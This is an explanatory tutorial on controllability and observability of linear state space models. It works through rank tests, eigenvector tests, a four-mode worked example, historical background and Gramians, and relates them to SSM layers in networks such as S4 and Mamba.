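# Controllability and Observability of Linear State Space Models: Which Inputs Steer the Output

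## What is a linear state space model, and where do sequence models contain one?

A state space model is a mathematical description of a system that changes over time in response to an input. The model links inputs to outputs through a state, a list of numbers that holds what the system retains of its past. In the textbook example of a cart on a spring, the input is the force on the cart, the state is the cart's position and velocity, and the output might be the position alone. Engineers have worked with such models since about 1960, largely because of Rudolf Kalman's work on control theory. They ask whether the inputs can bring the state to any chosen value (controllability) and whether the outputs are enough to determine the state (observability).

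Since 2021, some neural networks that process text, audio and DNA have included the same equations. In these language models, the inputs come from tokens, which are words and word fragments, and training sets the matrices that an engineer would otherwise choose. The engineers' questions about which inputs change the state, and which of those changes affect the output, therefore apply to these models too.

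### The equations

A linear state space model (SSM) that runs in discrete steps consists of two lines:

h_k = A h_(k-1) + B u_k

y_k = C h_k + D u_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, h_k is the state and y_k is the output. Suppose for now that the input and output are single numbers and that the state has N entries. A is an N-by-N matrix that determines how the state carries over from one step to the next. B is a column of N numbers that writes the new input into the state, and C is a row of N numbers that reads the output off the state. D is a single number that carries the input directly to the output. In neural networks D matters little to the analysis because the term D u amounts to a skip connection, as Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) point out in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. The model is time-invariant if A, B, C and D stay the same at every step, and time-varying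 if they change, as in Mamba, where they depend on the current token. Everything before the discussion of architectures below assumes the time-invariant case.

To see what one input does, start from an empty state and write out the first few steps:

h_0 = B u_0

h_1 = A B u_0 + B u_1

h_2 = A² B u_0 + A B u_1 + B u_2

Each step multiplies the previous state by A, so after j steps an input contributes A^j B times its value to the state. C maps the state to the output, so raising u_k by one unit changes the output j steps later by C A^j B, plus D when j = 0. This change does not depend on k or on the other inputs. Doubling an input doubles its effect, and the joint effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects.

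Together with D, the numbers C B, C A B, C A² B and so on therefore fully determine how the input affects the output. Gu and colleagues call this list a convolution kernel. They train their model by using the kernel to compute all the outputs of a long sequence in parallel, then switch to the step-by-step form to generate text one token at a time.

Much of the control literature, and some machine learning work such as *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025), writes the first line as h_(k+1) = A h_k + B u_k. An input then reaches the state one step later, and the response at lag j is C A^(j-1) B. This doesn't change the model in any substantive way, but formulas copied from one convention into the other are off by one step.

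### Modes

Powers of a matrix are hard to picture. They become easy when A is diagonal, that is, when all its entries off the main diagonal are zero. Each entry of the state then follows its own one-line recurrence, with no influence from the others. Such an independent component is a mode. If mode i has decay factor a_i, write weight b_i and read weight c_i, the whole response is a sum of separate terms:

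C A^j B = c_1 b_1 a_1^j + c_2 b_2 a_2^j + … + c_N b_N a_N^j

A mode with decay factor 0.5 loses half its content at every step. With a factor of 0.9, it takes between six and seven steps to lose half, and with 0.99 it takes about 69. A factor with magnitude above 1 would make the state grow without limit, so designers of these networks keep every factor's magnitude below 1.

Restricting A to diagonal form is less limiting than it seems, because any square matrix can be made diagonalisable by an arbitrarily small change to its entries. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) recall this standard fact of linear algebra in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*. Some decay factors in the diagonal form may be complex numbers, which come in pairs and describe modes that oscillate while they fade.

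The running example here has four modes:

A = diag(0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7), B = (1, 1, 1, 0) as a column, C = (1, 1, 0, 1), D = 0

Feed it a single input of 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards.

| Step | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.328 | 0 | 0.622 |
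| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.350 |

The output column is 0.9^j + 0.5^j. The two terms are equal at first, but by step 10 nearly all of the output comes from mode 1. Modes 3 and 4 do not appear in the formula. A system with only the first two modes would respond to every input sequence in exactly the same way, for reasons explained later.

The output can also be zero when the state is not. Suppose the same system receives an input of 1 at step 0 and −0.7 at step 1. The output at step 1 is 1.4 − 1.4 = 0, but the state is (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0). At step 2, with no further input, the output is 0.08, because modes 1 and 2 cancel in the output at step 1 but then decay at different rates.

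### The same system in other coordinates

It is tempting to read meaning into the individual entries of a state. The trouble is that one can describe the same system with endlessly many different states. Take any invertible matrix T and describe the state by new numbers g_k, with h_k = T g_k. The equations keep their form, with T⁻¹AT in place of A, T⁻¹B in place of B, and CT in place of C. The response stays put:

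(C T)(T⁻¹ A T)^j (T⁻¹ B) = C A^j B

Every T meets a T⁻¹ and cancels. No experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two versions apart.

Modes 1 and 2 of the example make a good test. Instead of the two modes, keep track of their sum s and their difference d. A little algebra gives

s_k = 0.7 s_(k-1) + 0.2 d_(k-1) + 2 u_k

d_k = 0.2 s_(k-1) + 0.7 d_(k-1)

y_k = s_k

The response is still 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. In these coordinates, the entries of B and C for d are zero, so the input does not directly change d, and d does not directly affect the output. Dropping d because of those zeros would still change the response to 2 × 0.7^j, which at lag 10 is 0.056 instead of 0.350, because A passes content from s to d and back. Zeros in B and C are safe to interpret on their own only when A does no such mixing.

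In diagonal coordinates with distinct decay factors, one can only reorder and rescale the modes. Rescaling a mode to halve b_i also doubles c_i, so the product c_i b_i is a property of the system, but the size of b_i alone depends partly on the chosen scale.

A change of coordinates that works on paper can fail on a computer. Gu and colleagues start training from a particular A, the HiPPO matrix, which was derived in earlier work to make a state retain the history of its input. They show that the matrix that diagonalises it has entries as large as 2^(4N/3). For N = 64 that is about 2^85, far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They instead use a numerically safe change of coordinates that leaves A diagonal apart from a small correction. Most later designs avoid the problem by starting from a diagonal A.

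### From a token to the linear system and back

Most of these networks do not learn A and B directly. They learn a system in continuous time, with a matrix A_c that gives rates of change and a matrix B_c that gives rates of input, and then convert it to steps of some length Δ. This is discretisation. The cleanest rule, zero-order hold, treats the input as constant during each step, which for a single mode gives

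A = exp(Δ A_c), B = (exp(Δ A_c) − 1) B_c / A_c

A mode with A_c = −1 and B_c = 1 has a decay factor of 0.9 when the step size is 0.105 and 0.5 when it is 0.693. The longer step makes the state decay more between one token and the next. It also gives the input more weight, raising B from 0.1 to 0.5. Danielle and Paulo, in a 2024 walkthrough of Mamba for interpretability researchers, note that Mamba keeps the exponential for A but simplifies B to Δ B_c. This gives 0.105 for the short step, close to the exact 0.1, but 0.693 for the long step, where the exact value is 0.5, so the approximation is only good when steps are small.

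The linear system sits deep inside the network. Software first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. In a Mamba layer the vector then passes through these operations:

1. A normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale, and a linear map widens it to twice as many channels.
2. A short convolution blends each channel with its own values at the three preceding tokens, and a nonlinear function follows.
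3. Each channel runs through its own linear state space model. This is where u, h and y live.
4. A gate, which the layer computes from the same token by a separate path, multiplies the result channel by channel.
5. A linear map narrows the vector again, and the layer adds it to the vector that came in (the residual connection).

The model stacks dozens of these layers, and a last linear map turns the final vector into scores for each possible next token. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies a simplified version, in which each token is 0 or 1 and passes through an embedding, Mamba, a small feed-forward network and a linear map.

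So the u and y in the equations are intermediate quantities, not tokens or words, and the network applies nonlinear functions before u and after y. Results about controllability apply exactly only to the linear part between them. Gu and colleagues state that their core module is linear but the deep network around it is not.

One reason to keep the core linear is speed, since linear recurrences are easy to run in parallel. Orvieto and colleagues found another when they removed the nonlinear function that an ordinary recurrent network applies to its state at every step. Accuracy rose on all four of the long-sequence tasks they report for this comparison. On ListOps, which asks for the value of nested list operations, it rose from 43.9% with the usual tanh function to 50.4% without it. The nonlinear blocks between the layers evidently supply enough nonlinearity for these tasks.

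### Four architectures, and who uses them

Gu and colleagues' S4 model brought the approach into wide use in 2021. It runs an independent time-invariant system on each channel, then mixes the channels. It was the first model to beat random guessing on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 steps. The Linear Recurrent Unit of Orvieto and colleagues drops the continuous-time system and directly learns a diagonal A with complex decay factors. It performs about as well as S4 on the same family of benchmarks, and its fixed matrices make it the easiest of the four to analyse with classical tools.

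*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the selective SSM, in which the current token sets B, C and the step size. Each channel has a state of 16 numbers. The 2.8-billion-parameter version has 5,120 channels per layer, so each layer has 81,920 state numbers. By default, the 16 continuous rates start at −1, −2 and so on down to −16. At a step size of 0.1, the upper end of the initial range, a newly initialized channel has modes with decay factors from 0.90 down to 0.20, a spread similar to that of the four-mode example.

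Mamba-2 simplifies A further. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, group the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and give all the modes in a head the same decay factor at any one step. This restriction makes training much faster and leaves room for a larger state. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, examine the released models, which range from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters and all have 128 modes per head. Papers write the state of a head as a matrix, in which each row is the 128-number state of one channel and all rows share the same A, B and C. Since A is a number times the identity matrix, changing coordinates leaves it unchanged, so the decay gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

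Language models with only such layers have mostly stayed small. Larger ones tend to be hybrids that include some attention layers, the Transformer component that accesses earlier tokens directly. One example is Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that AI21 Labs released in 2024. Dao and Gu tried various mixtures in a 48-layer model and measured perplexity, a score of prediction error in which lower is better. Mamba-2 layers alone scored 8.60, a Transformer scored 8.68, and replacing six of the Mamba-2 layers with attention lowered the score to 8.26.

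Work on attention-free models continues. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, a version of Mamba, to imitate a Transformer with a billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with the Transformer's 13.86. Shang and colleagues report that Mamba-3, also from 2026, matches the perplexity of Mamba-2 with half the state size. In October, NVIDIA (2026) published faster code for running Mamba-2 layers.

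### Why the state interests interpretability researchers

A Transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in memory, and each attention layer can read any of them. A Mamba layer instead stores information about earlier tokens in a state with a fixed number of entries, regardless of the text's length. When Dao and Gu tested Mamba-2 on recalling pairs of items from earlier in a sequence, performance improved consistently as they enlarged the state from 16 to 64 to 256.

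Within a layer, any token more than three positions back can influence the present output only through the state h. Shang and colleagues call the state "the only context memory of the layer", which is nearly right, but the short convolution also carries information forward from the three preceding tokens. Across layers the convolutions can add up, so a 64-layer model could in principle relay information across 192 positions without the state. In a hybrid model, attention also gives direct access to any earlier token within its range. The state is thus the main channel from past to present in these layers, and it is narrow enough that a researcher can hope to write down what goes in and what comes out.

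## When can inputs set the state, and when do outputs reveal it?

An input contributes a multiple of A^j B to the state j steps later, so the inputs can produce a given state if some combination of the columns B, AB, A²B and so on equals it. Controllability can therefore be checked with a few lines of linear algebra on these columns. Observability depends on a similar list of rows.

### Which states the inputs can bring about

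A system is controllable, or reachable, if some input sequence brings the state from zero to any chosen value. Suppose the state is zero before step 0 and m inputs follow, u_0 to u_(m-1). The state after the last of them is

h_(m-1) = B u_(m-1) + AB u_(m-2) + … + A^(m-1) B u_0

The inputs may be any numbers, so m successive inputs can produce exactly the linear combinations of B, AB, …, A^(m-1)B. Each further step adds one column to this list, but it makes new states reachable only if that column is not a combination of the earlier ones.

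In the running example, modes 1 and 2 have decay factors 0.9 and 0.5. Because B = (1, 1) for these two modes, a single input leaves them equal. A second input adds the column AB = (0.9, 0.5), which makes any pair of values possible. To get (1, 0), we solve 0.9 u_0 + u_1 = 1 and 0.5 u_0 + u_1 = 0, which gives u_0 = 2.5 and u_1 = −1.25. The first input sets both modes to 2.5. They decay to 2.25 and 1.25, and the second input then subtracts 1.25 from each.

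A third input would not extend the range, since two independent columns already cover the plane. With N modes, the range stops growing after at most N inputs. Kalman showed this in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, the 1960 paper that introduced controllability and observability. His proof uses the fact that once one column is a combination of the columns before it, so is every later column. Multiplying that combination by A moves every column in it one place along the list, which gives the next column as a combination of earlier ones. If the redundant column is among them, it can be replaced by its own combination of the columns before it. An N-dimensional space can contain at most N independent columns, so a redundant column must appear by column N + 1.

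The Cayley-Hamilton theorem gives the combination explicitly. The characteristic polynomial of A is det(xI − A), where I is the identity matrix. For a diagonal A it is the product (x − a_1)(x − a_2)…(x − a_N). By the theorem, substituting A for x gives the zero matrix. In the diagonal case, this is because the i-th diagonal entry of the result contains the factor a_i − a_i, which is zero. With decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, the polynomial is x² − 1.4x + 0.45, so A² = 1.4A − 0.45I, and the third column, A²B = 1.4AB − 0.45B, is a combination of the first two. For N modes the polynomial has degree N, so A^N and every higher power are combinations of I, A, …, A^(N-1).

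This gives Kalman's rank test. Put the first N columns side by side in the controllability matrix

R = [B AB A²B … A^(N-1)B]

The rank of a matrix is its largest number of independent columns, meaning columns none of which is a linear combination of the others. The system is controllable exactly when R has rank N. With several inputs, B has several columns and R is wider, but the same test applies.

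If a sequence of N inputs cannot produce a state, a longer sequence therefore cannot either. A time-invariant channel with 16 modes needs at most 16 steps to reach any state it can reach from zero. Extra steps may allow smaller inputs, but they don't make more states reachable.

### The reachable subspace

When R has a lower rank, the inputs can still reach every state that is a linear combination of its columns. These states form the reachable subspace. It contains the columns of B, and multiplying any state in it by A gives another state in it. Kalman's 1960 paper also characterises a system as controllable if no subspace smaller than the whole state space has both properties.

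Kalman (1968) points out in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* that the states outside the reachable subspace do not form a subspace. In the four-mode example, no input affects mode 4, so the reachable states are those whose fourth entry is zero. Neither (0, 0, 0, 1) nor (1, 0, 0, −1) is reachable, but their sum, (1, 0, 0, 0), is. "The unreachable part" of a system is therefore a loose term, because it depends on the coordinates chosen to complete the reachable subspace. When A is diagonal with distinct decay factors, the modes are a natural choice of coordinates, so mode 4 can safely be called unreachable.

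If the state starts at some other value h, then after m steps it equals A^m h plus the contribution of the inputs. In a controllable system the inputs can supply any difference between A^m h and the target state, so they can move the state from any value to any other. In the four-mode example, the initial value of mode 4 is multiplied by 0.7 at each step regardless of the inputs, so less than 1% of it remains after 13 steps.

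### Reaching a state and clearing it

Kalman's 1960 definition was different. A state was controllable if some input could drive it to zero in finite time, which was the natural aim for an engineer who wants to remove an error. The two definitions can give different results. For example, if the state is a single number with A = 0 and B = 0, any starting value becomes zero at the next step, but no input can produce a nonzero state.

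The paper avoided the conflict by assuming that A is invertible. To drive a state h to zero in m steps, the inputs must contribute −A^m h, which is possible only if A^m h lies in the reachable subspace. If h is reachable then A^m h is too, so inputs can drive any reachable state to zero in N steps. The converse requires an invertible A, which maps the reachable subspace one-to-one onto itself, so A^m h is reachable only if h is. In the 1968 lectures Kalman kept "controllable" for driving a state to zero, introduced "reachable" for reaching a state from zero, and called them "entirely different concepts". Usage still varies, and nLab's *controllability and observability* gives "reachability" as the usual term in automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between states. Here both words mean that inputs can reach any state from zero.

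The distinction rarely matters for a layer that discretises a continuous system, because the decay factor exp(Δ A_c) is never exactly zero, though it can come close. A mode with a rate of −16 and a step size of 1 keeps about a ten-millionth of its content from one token to the next, so the layer effectively clears it without relying on the input.

Limits on input size separate the two properties again. The rank test allows inputs of any size, whereas a real layer normalises its incoming vector, which keeps u in a modest range. Suppose every input lies between −1 and 1. Kalman's result for this case is that if the system is controllable and no eigenvalue of A (for a diagonal A, the decay factors) exceeds 1 in magnitude, the inputs can still drive every state to zero. However, they may not be able to reach every state. Mode 1 of the example can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so it cannot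 reach 11, even though the system containing modes 1 to 3 passes the rank test.

### Which states the outputs reveal

Now suppose someone knows the matrices and sees every input and output from step 0 onwards, but does not know the state at step 0. The system is observable if that information always determines the state uniquely. Each output is the sum of C A^k h_0 and terms that depend only on the known inputs. Subtracting those terms leaves

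C h_0, C A h_0, C A² h_0, …

Each row in the list C, CA, CA², … gives one linear equation for h_0. By the Cayley-Hamilton theorem, the rows from CA^N on are linear combinations of the first N, so their equations add no information about h_0. The first N rows form the observability matrix O. The system is observable exactly when O has rank N, because only then do the equations have a single solution.

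The earlier example of inputs 1 and −0.7 shows the calculation at work. They left the state at (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0), where the output was 0, and the next output, with no further input, was 0.08. An observer who knows that mode 4 is empty has two equations for modes 1 and 2:

x_1 + x_2 = 0

0.9 x_1 + 0.5 x_2 = 0.08

Their solution is x_1 = 0.2 and x_2 = −0.2, which is correct. An observer who did not know about mode 4 would need the next output, 0.112, as a third equation. But no number of outputs would reveal the 0.1 in mode 3, because C has a zero there.

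The unobservable subspace is the set of vectors v for which C A^j v = 0 at every j. Under the same inputs, two states that differ by such a vector always produce the same outputs. If they differ by any other vector, at least one of their next N outputs will differ. A single zero output does not place a state in the subspace, because C A^j v must also be zero at every later step. For example, (0, 0, 1, 0) is in the subspace, but (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0) is not, even though its current output is zero.

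The 1960 paper defined observability through linear readings of the state, which are weighted sums w h with a fixed row of weights w. A reading is observable if the outputs determine its value, so some readings of a system can be observable while others are not. These readings are similar to the linear probes used in interpretability research, which are weighted sums fitted to pick out a piece of information. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) treats a modern version called functional observability. Its rank test adds the row w to the bottom of O, and the outputs determine the reading if the rank stays the same. In the four-mode example, the content of mode 1 passes this test, but the sum of modes 1 and 3 fails, even though a probe with access to the state could read it.

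A time-reversed distinction applies here too. Kalman's 1960 theorem was about finding the present state from past outputs. The 1968 lectures call this constructibility and use "observability" for finding an earlier state from later outputs. If A = 0 and C = 0 and there are no inputs, the outputs contain no information about the state at step 0, but the state at step 1 must be zero. The two notions agree whenever A is invertible.

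### Duality

The two rank tests look alike because each is the other applied to transposed matrices. Transposing a matrix, written Aᵀ, turns its rows into columns. Transpose the stack O, and its rows become the columns

Oᵀ = [Cᵀ AᵀCᵀ (Aᵀ)²Cᵀ … (Aᵀ)^(N-1)Cᵀ]

The transpose of the observability matrix is the controllability matrix of a system with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B. A matrix and its transpose have the same rank, so the original system is observable exactly when this new system, its dual, is controllable. The dual's output matrix is Bᵀ, so by the same argument the original is controllable exactly when the dual is observable.

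A vector v is unobservable when Ov = 0, which means that v is orthogonal to every state the dual's inputs can reach. For a system with one input and one output, the dual has the same input-output response as the original, because each C A^j B is a single number and therefore equals its transpose.

In the four-mode example, A is diagonal, so it equals its own transpose. The dual therefore keeps A and swaps the weights, making B (1, 1, 0, 1) and C (1, 1, 1, 0). Mode 3 is reachable but invisible in the original and visible but unreachable in the dual, while the reverse is true of mode 4.

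Duality saves a second proof, and for Kalman it also linked two engineering problems that had separate theories: how best to steer a system to rest, and how best to estimate a signal from noisy measurements. The paper shows that a solution to one problem also solves the other on the dual system, with time running backwards.

### The eigenvector test

The rank test gives a verdict without a reason. A second test finds the quantity that the inputs cannot influence.

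A left eigenvector of A is a non-zero row w for which wA = λw, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying the state equation by w gives

w h_k = λ w h_(k-1) + (wB) u_k

The reading w h thus follows its own recurrence, independent of the rest of the state. If wB = 0, the input has no effect on the reading, and each step simply multiplies it by λ. A reading that starts at zero then stays at zero, so no state with non-zero w h is reachable from the zero state. The system is controllable exactly when no left eigenvector of A has wB = 0.

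Such a w therefore rules out controllability. For the converse, suppose R has rank below N. Then the rows w with wR = 0 form a non-zero space. If w is in this space, so is wA, because (wA)A^j B = wA^(j+1) B, which is zero for j < N - 1 because A^(j+1) B is part of R, and zero for j = N - 1 by Cayley-Hamilton. Multiplication by A therefore maps the space into itself. Any linear map from a non-zero space to itself has an eigenvector, possibly with complex entries, so the space contains a left eigenvector w of A, and wB = 0 because B is part of R.

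Textbooks usually test controllability by requiring the matrix [λI − A, B] to have rank N for every number λ. Only eigenvalues of A need checking, since λI − A already has full rank for any other λ. The system is observable exactly when no non-zero column v satisfies both Av = λv for some λ and Cv = 0. With no input, such an initial state v would produce the outputs C A^k v = λ^k C v = 0 at every step.

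This is now called the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test, after Vasile Popov, Vitold Belevitch and Malo Hautus, who published versions of it between 1966 and 1969. Kalman, lecturing in 1968, credited the eigenvector form to W. Hahn. Montanari and colleagues show that the two tests do not always agree for partial readings of the state. Their eigenvalue condition can hold when the rank condition fails, but not if A is diagonalisable, so this mismatch cannot occur in the diagonal systems used in this field.

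### The rule for diagonal systems

If A is diagonal with distinct decay factors, its left eigenvectors w are the rows with a single non-zero entry. When that entry is in position i, wB is proportional to b_i. With one input, the system is therefore controllable exactly when B has no zero entry. Likewise, with one output, it is observable exactly when C has no zero entry.

In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) defines both properties for systems with distinct eigenvalues. In coordinates where A is diagonal, a system is controllable if no row of B is zero and observable if no column of C is zero. Gilbert then proves that this definition agrees with Kalman's rank test.

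The proof comes down to a fact about polynomials, which also gives a recipe for the inputs. After inputs u_0 to u_(m-1), mode i holds

b_i (u_0 a_i^(m-1) + u_1 a_i^(m-2) + … + u_(m-1))

The bracket is a polynomial with the inputs as coefficients, evaluated at the decay factor a_i. Choosing inputs for a target state therefore means finding a polynomial with prescribed values at N points. If the points are distinct and no b_i is zero, exactly one polynomial of degree at most N − 1 has those values. For modes 1 to 3 of the example and the target (1, 0, 0), the polynomial must be 1 at 0.9 and 0 at 0.5 and 0.8. This polynomial is 25x² − 32.5x + 10, so the inputs are 25, −32.5 and 10.

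Inputs cannot set two modes independently if the modes have the same decay factor, because a polynomial cannot take two different values at one point. If mode 2's factor is changed to 0.9 to match mode 1's, both modes start empty, receive the same inputs and lose the same share at each step, so they always hold the same amount. The inputs can produce (1, 1) but never (1, 0). If the write weights differ, the two contents stay in the ratio b_1 to b_2. The eigenvector test identifies the combination of contents that the inputs cannot affect. The row w = (b_2, −b_1) is a left eigenvector because both modes shrink at the same rate, and wB = b_2 b_1 − b_1 b_2 = 0.

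Kalman described this example in 1960, using two identical first-order systems in parallel with one shared input. He noted that inputs can control the sum of their outputs but not the weighted difference of their states. Gilbert used nearly the same case to show that two systems can each be controllable alone but form an uncontrollable system when joined. Joining systems in series can also make the whole uncontrollable, even when all the decay rates differ.

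A single output is also not enough to determine two modes with equal decay factors. If C gives both modes weight 1, the output depends only on their sum at every step, so their difference can't be recovered from it.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives the general controllability rule for diagonalizable systems: the rows of B for modes that share a decay factor must be linearly independent. A group of q modes with the same decay factor therefore needs at least q inputs. Mamba-2 gives all 128 modes of a head the same decay factor and gives each channel one input. If B were fixed, a channel's inputs could reach only a single line in its 128-dimensional state. Mamba-2 avoids this limit because its B changes with every token, so the time-invariant theory does not apply.

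Discretisation can create equal factors that the continuous system did not have. Kalman showed that this happens when two modes decay at the same rate but their oscillation frequencies differ by a multiple of 2π/Δ. Both modes then have the same factor exp(Δ A_c) and look identical at the sampled moments. S4-type layers with complex rates could in principle have this problem. At a step size of 0.1, the frequencies would have to differ by a multiple of about 63 radians per unit of time.

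### Both tests on the four-mode example

The table lists the columns of R and the rows of O for the full example, mode by mode.

| | Mode 1 (0.9) | Mode 2 (0.5) | Mode 3 (0.8) | Mode 4 (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A²B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A³B | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CA | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| CA² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
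| CA³ | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.343 |

Mode 4 has all zeros in the upper half of the table, so R has rank at most 3. Modes 1 to 3 have distinct decay factors and non-zero write weights, so the rank is exactly 3. The fourth column of R is redundant because A³B = 2.2 A²B − 1.57 AB + 0.36 B, as one can check in any column of the table. In the lower half, mode 3 has the zeros, so O also has rank 3 by the same reasoning.

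The system is therefore neither controllable nor observable. The inputs can reach every state in which mode 4 is zero but no others, and the outputs reveal every mode except mode 3. The eigenvector test gives the same answer directly from the zero in B and the zero in C. Modes 1 and 2 pass both tests. Sorting the parts of a state by both tests leads to Kalman's four-part decomposition, which matters for how the inputs affect the outputs.

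Controllability and observability do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates with an invertible matrix T turns R into T⁻¹R and O into OT, which does not change their ranks. In the version of modes 1 and 2 that tracked their sum and difference, B was (2, 0) and AB is (1.4, 0.4). These two columns are independent, so the input can reach both quantities. It reaches the difference one step later than the sum because the second entry of B is zero.

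### Where the ideas came from

Kalman presented the 1960 paper in Moscow, at the first international congress on automatic control. He modeled the paper on Claude Shannon's information theory, which gives general laws of communication that hold for any device. Kalman wanted similar laws for control, starting with what can be done with a given system.

The concept of controllability came from a practical trick. In 1954 Kalman pointed out that a controller acting at regular intervals could bring the error of a linear system to exactly zero in a finite time, which engineers call a dead-beat response. Others had found such schemes before. The method worked in the usual cases, but nobody could prove that it worked in general, and Kalman eventually turned the property it relied on into a definition. The 1968 lectures describe an intermediate step in 1957, when Kalman realised that finding the fastest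 control meant writing the state as a combination of a certain sequence of vectors, with the control values as coefficients. This calculation gave 2.5 and −1.25 above.

The algebra behind the rank test appeared before controllability was defined. In 1957 Revaz Gamkrelidze, who worked with Lev Pontryagin in Moscow, required the determinant of (b, Ab, …, A^(n-1)b) to be non-zero, which is the rank test for one input. According to Kalman, Gamkrelidze came very close to defining controllability but used the condition to exclude awkward cases from a problem about fastest control. For several inputs, Gamkrelidze required each input to pass the test alone, which is stricter than controllability requires. If two inputs each drive a different one of two modes, they can control both modes together, but neither can alone.

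Kalman's and Gilbert's papers of 1963 both go back to a symposium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 1962. They addressed the common engineering practice of describing a system by its transfer function, a formula for how the output responds to the input. Gilbert showed that this formula leaves out every mode that is uncontrollable or unobservable. If such a mode grows instead of decaying, the system looks stable from the formula even as the growth threatens to damage the machine. Gilbert traced several faulty stability analyses in the literature to miscounted modes. Kalman credited Gilbert's results as instrumental in establishing the four-part decomposition.

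In the Moscow discussion, the Soviet engineer Lev Rozonoer raised an objection that is still relevant to neural networks. He argued that a theory limited to linear systems could not be called a general theory of control, since controllability and observability become imprecise for nonlinear systems. Kalman conceded that his results applied only to linear systems, but replied that he had not claimed more in the paper.

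### A verdict without a degree

Both tests return only yes or no. Changing the fourth entry of B from 0 to 0.000000001 makes the four-mode system controllable, because R then has rank 4. But setting mode 4 to 1 and the others to 0 in four steps would require a first input of 250 billion. Nearly equal decay factors also lead to large inputs. Two modes with factors 0.9 and 0.5 needed inputs of 2.5 and −1.25 to reach (1, 0). With 0.9 and 0.89 the inputs are 100 and −89, and with two equal factors there is no solution. The first two pairs both pass the rank test, despite the difference in input size, and the third fails.

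This is a serious limitation for trained networks, because training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero or two exactly equal decay factors. A system with one input and randomly chosen weights passes both tests with probability 1. If a newly initialised Mamba channel had its step size fixed at 0.1 and every entry of B fixed at 1, it would be controllable, because its 16 decay factors are all different. But setting the mode with rate −13 to 1 and the other 15 to 0 after 16 steps would require some inputs to exceed 100 trillion. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot even confirm the rank reliably here, because rounding errors obscure the differences between the columns.

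The last open problem listed in Kalman's 1960 paper is whether one could treat controllability and observability "as numeric quantities rather than just abstract properties".

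## How much input does a state take, and how strongly does it show in the output?

Control theorists answered Kalman's question with two matrices. The controllability Gramian P gives the least input energy needed to produce a given state, and the observability Gramian Q gives the output energy that a given state produces. The energy of a sequence is the sum of the squares of its values, so a hundred inputs of size 1 have an energy of 100.

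### The cheapest input

Stack m successive inputs into a column u, with the latest at the top. If the state was zero before them, the state after the last one is R_m u, where R_m = [B AB … A^(m-1)B]. When m is larger than the number of state entries, many different input sequences lead to the same state h. Least squares picks out the one with the smallest energy:

u = R_mᵀ (R_m R_mᵀ)⁻¹ h

Multiplying by R_m confirms that this sequence produces h. Any other sequence that does so has the form u + v with R_m v = 0. But then uᵀv = hᵀ(R_m R_mᵀ)⁻¹ R_m v = 0, so the energy of u + v is the energy of u plus the energy of v. No alternative can be cheaper than u, whose own energy is

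uᵀu = hᵀ P_m⁻¹ h

where

P_m = R_m R_mᵀ = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + … + A^(m-1) BBᵀ (Aᵀ)^(m-1)

P_m is the controllability Gramian over m steps. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) measures how hard a network is to control by the largest input energy hᵀ P_m⁻¹ h over all states h of length 1, which equals 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of P_m.

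The rank test also follows from P_m. For any vector v, vᵀ P_m v is the squared length of R_mᵀ v, which is zero only if v is orthogonal to every column of R_m. So for m ≥ N, P_m is invertible if and only if the system is controllable. If the system isn't controllable, no input, however large, can reach the states outside the reachable subspace.

### The output that a state leaves behind

Now suppose the state is h and no further input arrives. The outputs are Ch, CAh, CA²h and so on, and their energy over m steps is

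hᵀ Q_m h, where Q_m = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)^(m-1) CᵀC A^(m-1)

If m ≥ N, this energy is zero exactly when h lies in the unobservable subspace, so Q_m has full rank exactly when the system is observable. Q_m is also the controllability Gramian of the dual system.

P enters its formula through its inverse and Q enters directly, so a direction in which P is large takes little input energy to reach, and a direction in which Q is large produces a lot of output energy. In practice, a state that produces little output energy is hard to recover because outputs contain errors. If each output has an independent random error of variance σ², the least-squares estimate of h has error covariance σ² Q_m⁻¹, so the directions with little output energy have the largest errors. *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2025)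 makes the same connection for estimates of selected parts of a state.

### Letting the number of steps grow

Each further step adds a term to both sums, so with more time the input energy needed to reach a state never increases, and the output energy never decreases. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, the terms shrink geometrically and the sums converge to the matrices P and Q, written without a step count.

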